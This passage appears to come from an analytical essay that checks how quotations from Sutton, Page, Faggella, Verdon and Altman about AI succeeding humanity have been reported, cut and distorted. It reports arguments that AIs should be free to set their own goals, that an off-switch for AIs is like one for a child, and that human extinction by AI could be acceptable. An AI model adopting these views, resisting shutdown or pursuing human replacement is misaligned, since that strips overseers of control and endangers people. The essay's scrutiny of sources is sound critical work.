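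Patel didn't find kinship very comforting. The Nazis were human too, he said, and if we knew that the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or nation states, and that he was open to change because he considered the present situation "pretty bad". This is a poor answer. If ordinary people already have too little say over the most dangerous technologies, that is no reason to give them even less. Patel made a similar point with the Bolshevik Revolution, which was also a change from a bad situation. He would have wanted to know what kind of change it would be before supporting it.

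When Patel suggested teaching AIs honesty and integrity, as parents teach children, Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone could agree on. But he also said that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and he called this a very important point. This condition seldom appears beside his more famous remarks. An account of his views that omits it is unfair to him, because a takeover that killed everyone would plainly violate it.

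This condition is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. A change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, but if succession is inevitable, a refusal would fail. He did not explain what should happen if most people said no. It is therefore fair to quote him as hoping for a voluntary succession, but not as saying that people could stop it.

He has not retreated from this view since. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk recorded on 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026) wrote that one can see AI as an unavoidable stage in the history of the universe, and that anyone who sees it that way should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

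### How Jacobin joined his words

One quotation has done more than any other to suggest that Sutton would be unmoved by the killing of everyone alive. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, Lovely (2024) reported that Sutton said in a 2015 talk to suppose that "everything fails" and AI "kill[s] us all", and then asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life" in the universe. Lovely has since written a book about what its subtitle calls the AI industry's race to replace us and how to stop it, which *Jacobin* reviewed in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). His opposition to that race is a good reason to check the quotation, though it is not evidence that he misquoted anyone.

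The sentence joins two short fragments and a question with words that Lovely supplied. He linked it to a point almost 31 minutes into a video of the talk. The words do not appear on the Puerto Rico slides, but that proves little, because lecturers say many things that are not on their slides, and Sutton gave another talk on the future of AI to a class in September of that year. Only the recording can show what Sutton meant by "everything" and how much he said between the words about killing and the question.

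The gap could change the meaning. Lovely shortened the quotation fairly if Sutton described the worst case and immediately asked whether it would be so bad. But if the question came from a passage about humans becoming less important, Lovely has made Sutton seem indifferent to a massacre when he was talking about a loss of status.

Sutton's later statements make the fair reading more likely. He told Lovely that "biological extinction, that's not the point", and that our understanding and consciousness can go on "without meat humans". He gave a similar but conditional answer when the *Wall Street Journal* asked him about AIs that wanted to wipe us out. The joined version is therefore credible, but the article alone does not verify it. Even if it is accurate, it reports what Sutton would think if his plans failed and omits the plans themselves, which on his slides from that year were to share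 power and set up institutions so that things worked out well. A campaigner would do better to quote what he told Lovely, which addresses the same subject directly and needs no joining.

Lovely's own descriptions go further than the quotations. He later calls Sutton "the scientist ready to say his goodbyes to 'meat humans'". Sutton had said that something valuable could survive without them, but not that he was ready for them to go.

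The article also shows how easily a reply can mislead when quoted alone. Bengio told Lovely that Sutton and Page were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that "this should be criminalized", which could sound like a demand to prosecute people for their opinions. When Lovely asked what exactly he wanted to outlaw, Bengio said efforts to build AI systems that could overpower us and that have "their own self-interest by design". This would ban a kind of engineering, but it would still severely restrict Sutton's programme, because Sutton thinks some AIs should be free to set their own goals.

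### The "cheerful apocalyptics"

In an October 2025 essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, David A. Price calls the influential few who hold such views the Cheerful Apocalyptics. In the passages Slashdot reproduces, Price says he came across the view through a reposted message by Sutton, and then went to interview him.

Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with it if the AIs decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". He said most species eventually go extinct. Humans are the most interesting part of the universe now, he said, but he could imagine a time when they no longer were. If humans really were keeping the universe from becoming as good as it could be, he added, "I think it would be OK".

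This is the clearest evidence that Sutton accepts succession even in its violent form, because Price put the violent form to him and he did not reject it. But his answer depends on a large "if", and he did not say that humans are holding the universe back or that AIs would be entitled to decide whether we are. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the wish for voluntary change he expressed to Patel in the same year. He may have been discussing an extreme hypothetical with Price and a preferred policy with Patel, or he may not have worked out which commitment should take priority.

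Price argues that his subjects make two value judgements even when they claim only to be describing the future. They find the human body distasteful because they see it as slow and fragile, and they accept a version of "might makes right". The second charge does not fit Sutton very well. He expects the most intelligent beings to gain power, and he has asked why a smarter AI shouldn't be more powerful, but he objects to enslaving AIs on the grounds that the powerful should not coerce others merely because they can. A better criticism would be that he worries more about humans dominating AIs than about the reverse.

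The quotations in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, a response to Price's essay on the site Futurism, are accurate, but the wording around them is harsher than Price's. Sutton, the article's "distinguished advocate" for the view, stated his opinion to a national newspaper and did not express a hope, so the headline's "Secretly Hoping" does not describe him. The article also says that he finds nothing "sacred" about humankind and its biological form, whereas Sutton was speaking of human DNA. The difference matters to someone who thinks that what is best about humanity could survive in another body. Anyone who knows the essay only from this headline will have a false idea of it.

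Landymore's main criticism is that successionists treat humanity as expendable while also giving it a vital role in the cosmos, as the stepping stone to something better. These two views don't contradict each other, since something can be essential to reaching a goal and unnecessary afterwards. He makes a stronger point when he asks why any of this should be a cosmic imperative. Sutton invites us to take the universe's point of view, but the universe can't judge whether it is interesting, and so far only humans can make that judgment.

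Readers on Slashdot were less patient. One called the people in the essay "traitors to their own species". Another replied that the accusation was tribal and assumed that only human intelligence matters. A third thought that talk of fair competition between minds was a cover for letting billionaires keep everything while the rest of humanity starved. Someone else asked why a superintelligence would obey billionaires. The third reader attributed a hidden motive to the speakers that nothing in the excerpts supports, and replaced their view about the value of machines with a familiar view about rich people, which some critics may find easier to argue with.

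### Faggella's worthy successor

Unlike Sutton, the AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has made succession an explicit goal. According to Landymore, Faggella argues that the purpose of developing AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. This is a wish rather than a forecast, because he is saying what the technology ought to be for. He has also discussed the idea at length with the journalist Robert Wright, in a podcast episode that Wright published in *AI After Us* under the subtitle "The 'Succession' Scenario".

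Calling for a "worthy" successor implies that some successors would be unworthy, so a person who holds that view can regard replacement by the wrong machine as a disaster. They could even support slowing AI development until people know how to recognize a worthy one. Yudkowsky and Soares also endorse building such minds one day, but they disagree with anyone who would let the successor dispose of the humans still alive.

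The sentence that Price and Landymore quote leaves out the condition that a successor be "worthy". Faggella told Price that opposable thumbs, which he preceded with an obscenity, will not be the "eternal locus of all moral value" until the heat death of the universe. His literal claim is that moral value will not belong to humans alone forever, and many people who hope to meet friendly aliens could agree with that. An advocate who wants to show that Faggella is a successionist should quote his call for a successor, including the word "worthy", because it is stronger evidence than the more memorable line about thumbs.

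### Standing, control and a voice in policy

Lovely, Price and Landymore all rely on Sutton, as do ControlAI and the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They are all quoting one person, though a reader who follows the subject may get the impression that there are many. His importance as evidence therefore has to come from his influence.

Sutton is highly regarded as a scientist. When he lectured at MIT in 2026, Daniela Rus, who directs its computer science and AI laboratory, called his work "both foundational and still actively agenda setting", as The Tech (2026) reported. But people who respect his work do not necessarily follow his views. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform those that rely on knowledge programmed in by people. Patel told him that others had used the essay to justify scaling up large language models,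 the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede these models. If leading companies can draw on his most famous essay and still pursue an approach he considers mistaken in his own field, it would be rash to assume that they have adopted his philosophy of the cosmos.

Landymore notes that Sutton is not "calling the shots at big tech firms", which is still true, but he now has a firm of his own. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which he founded with a former student to build agents that learn continuously from experience. They aim to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. As a founder, Sutton can act on his beliefs in ways he could not as a professor, and he believes that some AIs should choose their own goals. Campaigners therefore have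 reason to ask what Oak Lab will let its agents do and whether anyone will be able to turn them off. Sutton's remarks do not answer those questions, and Oak Lab is not among the companies that train the largest models.

Page has far more corporate power than Sutton, but his view is known only from other people's accounts. No speaker in these articles both endorses succession on the record and controls a leading AI company.

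Sutton also speaks publicly about policy, though he has no power to make it. At a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, he said that organisations and people who gain from the fear of AI had "exaggerated and stoked" it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes a speech in which he combined that warning with the claim that part of humanity's role in the universe is to create intelligent machines. The abstract of his 2026 talk makes the same two points one after the other. Sutton thinks we should embrace our successors, and he also argues against the central controls that might delay them. Advocates usually fail to show this connection between belief and conduct.

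Sutton also opposes controls on AI for a reason that doesn't depend on his views about succession: he thinks people should cooperate without a central authority. Many people who share that reason don't want humanity to be replaced. A legislator who hears Sutton testify against regulation is entitled to know what future he would accept, but his views aren't evidence of what other witnesses who oppose the bill believe.

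An employer's reaction can also help show how much influence a speaker has. If a company dismissed an engineer for posting that human extinction would be acceptable, that would suggest his opinion did not guide the company, or at least that its managers did not want to be associated with it. It would not show what they believed in private, since a company might dismiss someone for an embarrassing post even if half its board agreed with it. The post would still be evidence that some people who build AI hold this view, but after the dismissal the engineer would be a poor example of someone with power over AI.

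## Reports of what someone said in private

Anyone can check Sutton's words against slides and transcripts, but campaigners who quote Larry Page have to rely on people who heard him argue with Elon Musk about AI. In every account, Page insulted Musk by calling him a "specieist" (the spelling varies), meaning someone who favours his own species over digital forms of life. The accounts differ on when he said it and, more importantly, on whether he would have accepted the end of humanity.

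### What the guests heard

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was there and published his account before the others. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Page and Musk debated AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened. Page argued that the cosmos would naturally evolve from biological to digital life, that people should welcome this, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if they let digital minds be free. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this, or that the military would take the technology over. Musk kept asking why he was so sure that digital life would spare what people value. Page called Musk a specieist more than once, for looking down on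 some life forms merely because they were made of silicon.

In this version Page never says that human extinction would be acceptable. He expects things to go well, which is different from not minding if they go badly. Tegmark also describes the position in his own words and calls it "digital utopianism". Tegmark says that Sutton defended the same position in Puerto Rico that January, but Sutton's slides from there propose that humans and AIs share power, so the label evidently covers views much milder than a wish for our replacement.

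Six years later, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article, reconstructed the scene. It placed the conversation beside a fire pit at a party with more than 30 guests, some of whom moved closer to listen. In this account, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case the machines would destroy humanity. The prediction about merging makes Page sound less hostile to humans than the one about competition, since a competition for resources has losers and the article does not report what he thought would happen to them.

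The *Times* reporters spoke to two people who had attended, but did not name them. Either could be Tegmark or Musk, so the account may not add any new witnesses. Page has a vocal cord condition and was speaking in a whisper, outdoors, late at night, so the guests probably heard the gist of his argument better than its exact wording.

Tegmark had reason to favor Musk. Musk had pledged money for AI safety research at the Puerto Rico conference, which Tegmark's institute hosted, and IEEE Spectrum puts the resulting gift at $10 million. Musk's endorsement of *Life 3.0* also appears on Penguin Random House's page for the book. But Tegmark writes about Page with affection. He says Page destroyed his childhood idea of billionaires as arrogant, and recalls recommending a children's book to him earlier that day. In the same chapter he warns that people who know each other's positions only from quotations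 in the media probably think they disagree more than they do. His account does not read like an attempt to make Page look monstrous, and it is the best available evidence of what Page argued that night.

### Musk under oath

Musk told the story again on 28 April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk dated the conversation to 2015 and told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist. In Dawn's fuller account, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied "that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

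This is much stronger than anything in Tegmark's account, because here Page considers everyone's death and accepts it. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, since Tegmark was summarising a debate that lasted hours and may have left the exchange out. *Dawn* also reports that Musk learned of Page's attitude from "discussions", in the plural, so the exchange may have happened on a different evening. In that case, though, Musk could be the only witness.

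Musk had a large stake in the trial, where he sought more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission as a nonprofit. He also runs a competing AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that his complaint was sour grapes, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he acknowledged on the stand that xAI operates for profit. The quarrel with Page helps explain why Musk wanted a nonprofit, since he testified that it was meant to be the opposite of Google. But his case required only that he left the conversation alarmed, not that Page said extinction would be fine. So he had little need to invent the line, though he had good reason to tell the story vividly.

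Testifying under oath made lying riskier for Musk, but it did not improve his memory of a conversation almost eleven years earlier. Proving that he lied about a private remark nobody recorded would also be very hard. Axios calls the anecdote "oft-told", and people who often tell a story may come to remember the telling better than the event.

### Two dates for one quarrel

Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013. Fortune (2023), following the book, places it at a birthday celebration that year, shortly before Musk tried to persuade Demis Hassabis not to sell his AI company, DeepMind, to Google. An extract from the biography, *The control key* (Readly, 2023), gives the argument as the reason Musk was dismayed to hear of the planned sale.

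Each date suits the event that the storyteller wants to explain. A quarrel in 2013 could explain why Musk opposed the DeepMind sale. A quarrel in July 2015 would have come too late for that, but it could explain the founding of OpenAI a few months later. Isaacson may have the wrong year, or the two men may have had much the same argument more than once. Musk was certainly worried about Page before the Napa party. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published two months before the party, describes his fear that Page might be building a fleet of robots capable of destroying mankind. Science Friday's *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk* reprints the passage.

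The insult may not be what ended the friendship. Musk called it "the last straw", according to Metz and colleagues, but Fortune says the break came when he hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google for OpenAI. A quarrel about the future of humanity makes a better origin story than a dispute over staff, which may be a reason to doubt Musk's version.

### How the remark changed as people repeated it

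Details of the story changed as journalists and bloggers repeated it. Business Insider's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023) retold the *Times* version and added Isaacson's, noting that Isaacson gave a different year. Scott Alexander quoted that article in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) but left out a passage in the middle. His excerpt begins with Page's accusation at the 2015 party and ends with Musk's reply that he is pro-human. The reply comes from Isaacson, who dated it to 2013, but the excerpt makes the two remarks look like a single exchange from one evening.

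David Price's essay on the Cheerful Apocalyptics draws on Tegmark's book, but the Slashdot summary dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out. Landymore writes that Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step". He credits Tegmark with the recollection and carefully says only that Page "may be" a proponent of succession. But the quoted words are Tegmark's paraphrase, and many readers will assume they are Page's own.

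The shortest version is in Sigal Samuel's Vox report on successionists, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Samuel writes that Page accused Musk of speciesism because Page thought we should let digital minds take over. The sentence has no named witness or caveat, so readers cannot tell that it rests on other people's memories. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is better here because it quotes the *Times*, which shows readers where the story comes from.

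The errors are small, and none attributes to Page a view he plainly did not hold. But several articles repeating the remark can look like separate confirmations when they all come from the same few guests.

### What Page's silence shows

Page did not respond to the *Wall Street Journal*. His silence is not necessarily an admission, even though he has had years to correct a story that makes him look indifferent to human life and could do so in one sentence.

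Page's silence would be strong evidence for the story only if he usually corrected false reports about himself. Suppose, with invented figures, that he would ignore a true story 95% of the time and a false one 80% of the time, because he dislikes publicity or his lawyers tell him not to comment. Someone who had thought the odds were two to one that the story was true should then raise them to about 2.4 to one. His silence also doesn't show which version of the story he is declining to deny. He might agree that he called Musk a specieist but object strongly to the line about extinction.

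### A kinder reading

Page may have expected our successors to have experiences worth having, and objected only to the idea that such experiences matter less in a machine. Isaacson's version supports this. In the Readly extract, Page asked why consciousness would not be just as valuable if someone could replicate it in a machine. He was asking about a conscious machine, and someone can agree that its consciousness would be just as valuable without accepting that the machine may kill anybody. Page's prediction that humans would merge with machines also fits, since people who hope to merge presumably expect part of themselves to continue.

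One detail in *Life 3.0* seems to count against this reading. Over dinner, before the debate with Musk, Page argued that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. That could mean he did not care whether our successors felt anything, but he may have been talking about what machines would be able to do. Tegmark, who does worry about AI, makes a similar point in the same chapter. He says consciousness is irrelevant to the risk because we will be affected by what an AI does, not by how it feels.

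Alexander explains why the details matter. He first thought that Page's values and Musk's could not be reconciled, then found that he could imagine one future in which he would side with Page and another in which he would side with Musk. In the first, AIs with recognisable hopes live peacefully with humans for a while, then settle the galaxy, making art and arguing about philosophy. In the second, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would be more willing to accept successors who were conscious, were distinct individuals and did not replace us by force. He also bets that Page would side with humans against an alien fleet that came to kill us, however advanced the aliens were. If he is right, Page never believed that a species has the right to take over just because it is more intelligent.

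Alexander doubts that merging with AI will save us. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any partnership between human brains and AI to become pointless in the same way.

On the kinder reading, then, Page did not want people dead, but he could still be accused of overconfidence. Tegmark heard him argue that the outcome was almost certain to be good if people set digital minds free, which is alarming enough from someone with a large share of the votes at Google's parent company. A campaigner who quotes that argument, and names Tegmark as the source, has better support than one who says that Page would be fine with human extinction.

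### "A friend of mine"

At least the Page story has a named speaker, a named witness and a date. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, offered much less when Steven Bartlett asked him on his podcast what motivates the heads of AI companies. Hampton reproduces the exchange in *The most important summary of Tech Lord motivation for A.I*. Harris said a friend had interviewed many of the top people at the companies and reported back to him and some others. He then read out the friend's summary. According to the summary, a lot of these people, when pressed, fall back on determinism, then on "the inevitable replacement of biological life with digital life", and finally on the claim that this would be a good thing anyway. It also describes them as longing to meet the most intelligent entity they have ever met, and as feeling that they will die either way, so they would rather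 light the fire and see what happens.

Two people, the friend and Harris, stand between the company leaders and Bartlett's audience. Somebody then transcribed the podcast and Hampton copied the transcript to his blog, so his readers are four steps away from whatever the leaders said. The last two steps matter least, because anyone can compare the transcript with the recording. Nobody outside Harris's circle can check the first step. The audience does not know who the friend is, how many leaders he or she interviewed, which companies they ran, what he or she asked, or whether anyone took notes.

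The summary also combines what several people said, so it does not show that any one of them made all three claims. Some of the leaders may have offered only the forecast. The remark about an "ego religious intuition" is surely the friend's diagnosis, since hardly anyone would describe their own motives that way. The speakers' seniority is uncertain too, because Harris introduces them as "the very top people", but the friend's words, as Harris reads them, are "a lot of the tech people I talk to".

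Bartlett called it "the perfect description of the private conversations". He has met many business leaders, so his agreement is some evidence, but he named nobody either. Harris said he had heard about a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies who, faced with a 20% chance that everyone dies and an 80% chance of utopia, would clearly accelerate. Bartlett replied that he had heard almost exactly the same thing from a friend who had spoken to the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Bartlett's story may not confirm Harris's, because both men may have heard about the same founder, or even the same conversation, by different routes. Also, a person who accepts that gamble in the hope of utopia is not saying that AI should replace us.

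Jasmine Sun, another journalist who talks to people in the industry, describes more varied motives among the people building AI in San Francisco, according to Qureshi's summary of a June 2026 podcast interview. Some are sincerely optimistic about humanity, some are technological determinists, some fear ending up in a "permanent underclass", and some believe in building a worthy successor. Her account also summarizes private conversations, so it cannot refute Harris's friend, but it is a good reason not to attribute the friend's three claims to company leaders in general.

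### Talk at dinners and conferences

Jaron Lanier describes conversations he heard firsthand. According to Slashdot's excerpt of Price's essay, Lanier mentioned in the *New Yorker* in March 2025 that people at AI conferences kept voicing an idea he called "crazy", that having children makes someone too attached to humanity. The *New Yorker* piece is evidently "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", which Lanier's website dates to 22 March. He told Price that AI researchers regularly said such things at dinners and parties. He said some of them feel that a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI, when humans should get out of the way.

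Price heard about these researchers from one named source, Lanier. Lanier works at Microsoft, though he does not speak for it, so he has plenty of opportunity to hear such talk. But he identifies no speaker and describes a general feeling, so we can't tell whether he heard the remark about children from two people or fifty. He also told Price that few people hold the belief. That is compatible with hearing about it all the time, because people at dinner parties discuss many ideas they don't hold and repeat startling ones.

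### Samuel at the symposium

Samuel's report for Vox is stronger evidence than any of these, because she was present and wrote as a reporter. In September 2025 she attended an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Daniel Faggella, the organiser, let her in on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American policy on AI.

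Samuel's best evidence is a conversation over drinks afterwards. The man beside her, a researcher at one of the major AI companies, said it would be okay if humans did not survive at all. He reasoned that AIs have trained on human text, so the human spirit would live on in some sense. "So on the cosmic level," he told her, "I'm okay with it." Samuel heard him herself and knows enough about him to describe his job. If she reported him accurately, at least one person at a major AI company accepts human extinction. The remark doesn't show how much influence he has, because readers don't learn which company employs him or whether he has any say in what it builds.

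The list of companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also go to a symposium out of curiosity, to argue, or to meet someone. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went and told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Samuel went too, and her article calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists. Not all the guests who stayed for drinks called themselves successionists. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep some version of humanity going, and a biologist wanted to merge humans with AI but expected only a select group to survive. An Anthropic employee who accepts an invitation is somewhat more likely than a random colleague to sympathise with the idea, but that doesn't make him a believer, and it certainly doesn't commit Anthropic to the idea.

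Samuel writes that successionism "is not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. People from leading companies and think tanks attended the event, which gives some support to the claim about influence. But Faggella, who organised it, undermined the claim that the view is not fringe when he told Carson that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with Carson. Faggella was joking a little, but he plainly did not think that most people outside the event shared his own view.

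### Why a taboo makes private reports tempting

Samuel says she could not name the guests because they know their view is taboo. This gives advocates a respectable reason for using private reports. If people who accept human extinction keep quiet in public, the public record will undercount them, and counting only signed statements would reward people for hiding their views. The effect is probably strongest inside the companies. Sutton and Faggella can speak freely, but an employee who publicly says he is okay with extinction may lose his job.

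The same taboo makes it easy to believe too much. An advocate who assumes that successionists hide their views can treat a lack of public statements as proof that they hide them well, and then no amount of silence could count as evidence against his assumption. Private remarks can also be insincere. People at a party may exaggerate to seem bold or unsentimental, especially when the host has just won loud applause for calling the preservation of our species silly. The researcher on the balcony may have meant what he said, or he may have been enjoying its effect on a journalist.

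How well an anonymous quotation can be checked also depends on who withholds the name. When a reporter does, she knows who spoke and can go back to ask what he meant, and her editors can ask her how she knows. Harris's listeners have only his word that the friend exists and did the interviews, and Harris has only the friend's word for what the leaders said. His account gives a journalist good reason to question the leaders directly, but it is poor evidence to put before a legislator.

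## Jokes, pseudonymous posts and shortened clips

Nobody disputes that Guillaume Verdon posted as Beff Jezos, that Sam Altman joked about the end of the world in 2015, or that Peter Thiel hesitated in 2025 when an interviewer asked whether he wanted the human race to endure. Their words are much less in doubt than those in the stories about Larry Page. But readers can still misjudge how serious Verdon and Altman were, and they may never hear what Thiel said next.

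### The e/acc notes

Verdon launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022 with a tweet that is hard to take entirely seriously. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he introduced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and that several people replied asking what it was. At various times he has called e/acc a "memetic optimism virus", a form of spirituality and "not a cult". He once quipped about his start-up, "If you knew what I was building, you'd try to ban it", and it would be foolish to quote that as a confession.

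The movement's written principles are much more sober and contain hardly any jokes, though Verdon, writing as Beff in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, calls them "quickly put together". He starts from the idea that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and use up energy from its surroundings. In his account, life does this by copying itself, and intelligence helps by finding patterns that lead to more resources. He counts capitalism as a form of intelligence because markets direct resources to whoever can use them. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and build bigger, smarter civilisations that consume more energy. Most of that energy is far from Earth, and he thinks intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars.

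Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and he counts himself among its post-humanists. He predicts that people will one day view the claim that improving humans is the only moral way forward much as we now view the belief that the sun goes round the Earth. He adds that we would not exist if every earlier species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots. He also wants people to work directly on technology to move consciousness into machines.

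He doesn't call for anyone's death, and moving consciousness into machines could mean uploading human minds. But a sentence on the e/acc website, which Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten, makes that interpretation less likely: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." Someone who wanted to preserve human minds in better hardware would be unlikely to say they had no affinity for the structure of those minds.

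A reader of the notes replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should nourish younger living things. The story is a good objection to Verdon's step from physics to advice, because even if the universe does favour civilisations that use more energy, nobody is obliged to help it. The objection assumes that he means what he says, and the trouble he took over the argument suggests that he does.

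Verdon is less indifferent to what replaces us than his critics suggest. People who have searched his posts report that he has described the successors he hopes for as conscious or capable of enjoyment, and has said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. He tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would be clever but feel nothing, because he expects conscious ones to outcompete them. He has not shown that this prediction about evolution is true. Alexander considers the possibility that only a tiny share of the useful ways of processing information are conscious. If so, competition could favour the zombies, and Verdon, by his own values, would have reason to regret the result.

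### Verdon under his own name

A pseudonym makes it harder to know whether a writer is serious. People use pseudonyms to play a character, but also to say things that might get them fired. Verdon seems to have done both. In a 2023 Twitter conversation with Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he was still speaking as Beff when he explained how the movement began. He said he had worked in physics and had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", and that he and some friends used to talk online about the meaning of life. They also enjoyed "ripping on" effective altruists and AI safety. He was mocking his opponents and explaining his own beliefs in the same conversation.

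*Forbes* identified him that December. Lex Fridman then interviewed him under his own name. According to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, the *Forbes* article merged his two identities. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) introduces another interview, about his company's efforts to ensure that AGI arrives quickly and stays beyond the control of any single corporation or government. That aim is about which people or institutions have power over AI, and someone could share it while wanting humans to remain in charge forever. It is also compatible with everything in the notes, so stating it does not retract them.

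Some of Verdon's posts are excusable as irony, but not the ones that repeat his written principles. For example, his "Yes. Correct" reply about non-human consciousness affirms a position that the notes set out at length.

### The *Business Insider* headline

Alexander gives the headline of *Business Insider*'s article as "Effective Accelerationists Don't Care If Humans Are Replaced By AI". *Effective X* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a longer version, dated 30 December 2023, in which the movement doesn't care "as long as they're there to make money from it". The addition changes the accusation, because people who expect to be around to make money evidently don't expect AI to replace *them*. A reader might therefore think the article was about jobs.

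The principles support the shorter headline as a description of their writers. The headline is even too mild in one respect, because Verdon argues that staying "perpetually anchored to the human form" would hold intelligence back. The notes don't support the part about money. Verdon admires markets because he thinks they help civilisation find and use energy, and he does not mention getting rich. Mother Jones suspects that e/acc's supporters mainly want a moral justification for getting "ridiculously rich", which may be true of some of them but is a guess about their motives.

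The headline is least reliable as a claim about the whole movement. Verdon attributes post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc". Mother Jones, which also concludes that adherents are not committed to people in the long run, describes e/acc as some guys "whipping up a canon" rather than a formal intellectual movement. There is no membership list, and someone who puts "e/acc" in a profile may never have read the notes. A commenter on Language Log pointed out that even the movement's merchandise shop is little evidence of its size, because anyone can set up an online shop in a few hours.

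Some followers did take the ideas seriously. A supporter named Pandey told The Independent that e/acc's ethical system closely matched the "utility function" he tries to optimise in his own life. When critics objected to Verdon's stated comfort with machines replacing biological humans, Pandey defended it as evolution, not extinction. The same article describes a rave, co-sponsored by Verdon's company, where people danced under a banner that read "ACCELERATE OR DIE", but a slogan like that is poor evidence of what they believed.

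*Business Insider* also used a joke as evidence. It quoted Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, as saying that effective altruists and e/acc are "mostly the same people" who differ only over whether "humanity getting wiped out is a problem". This is a good joke about two groups with similar habits of thought, but it doesn't report anything a member of e/acc said. Another commenter on Language Log, presumably also joking, then went beyond Shear's suggestion of indifference and wished that e/acc's followers could find work "that doesn't involve plotting the end of humanity".

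An advocate can fairly say that e/acc's founder and some of its followers would accept, and even welcome, non-human successors. The notes are better evidence for this than the headline.

### Altman's great companies

Altman made his joke in June 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Mike Curtis, an Airbnb vice-president, was interviewing him on stage at a company conference. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in a 'mega-bubble'*, reported the best lines from the interview. Altman said, when discussing the market for artificial intelligence, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies."

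In Weinberger's next item, Altman said that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Weinberger lists the remarks by topic and leaves out Curtis's questions, so readers can't tell how quickly one remark followed the other or whether the audience laughed. But together the two remarks make it fairly clear that Altman thought AI might be catastrophic and wanted the government to spend a huge sum to prevent that.

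Altman's joke works only if the end of the world is bad. He offers great companies as an absurdly small consolation, and the "but" would make no sense if he welcomed the outcome. He doesn't say that AI deserves to inherit the Earth or that anything valuable would survive us. Like Musk's comparison of humans to pets, it is a joke about a danger. It isn't a careful estimate either, so "probably most likely" shouldn't be read as putting the chance of extinction above 50%.

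In the same interview, Altman said that people are more sensitive to "theatrical extreme risk" than to slow, boring risk. He was explaining why people would rather live near a coal plant than a nuclear one, but quoted beside the joke, the remark might suggest that he thought fear of AI was theatrical. If he had dismissed the danger of AI, he would have had no reason to propose spending $100 billion on it.

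The Future of Life Institute was delighted at the time. In *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, published on the institute's website, Galef (2015) quoted both remarks as evidence that Altman was concerned about whether AI would share human values. Galef noted that $100 billion was about 10,000 times the institute's own research grants, and joked that it might be time to run Altman-for-president advertisements.

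Altman had also written seriously about the subject. The post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces two essays he wrote before OpenAI existed, the first on why people should be afraid of machine intelligence and the second on what they should do about it. In his blog post *Technology predictions*, Altman called for regulation that would provide a way to observe progress and cover both deliberate misuse and accidents. His example was someone using machine intelligence to wreak havoc on financial markets or air traffic control.

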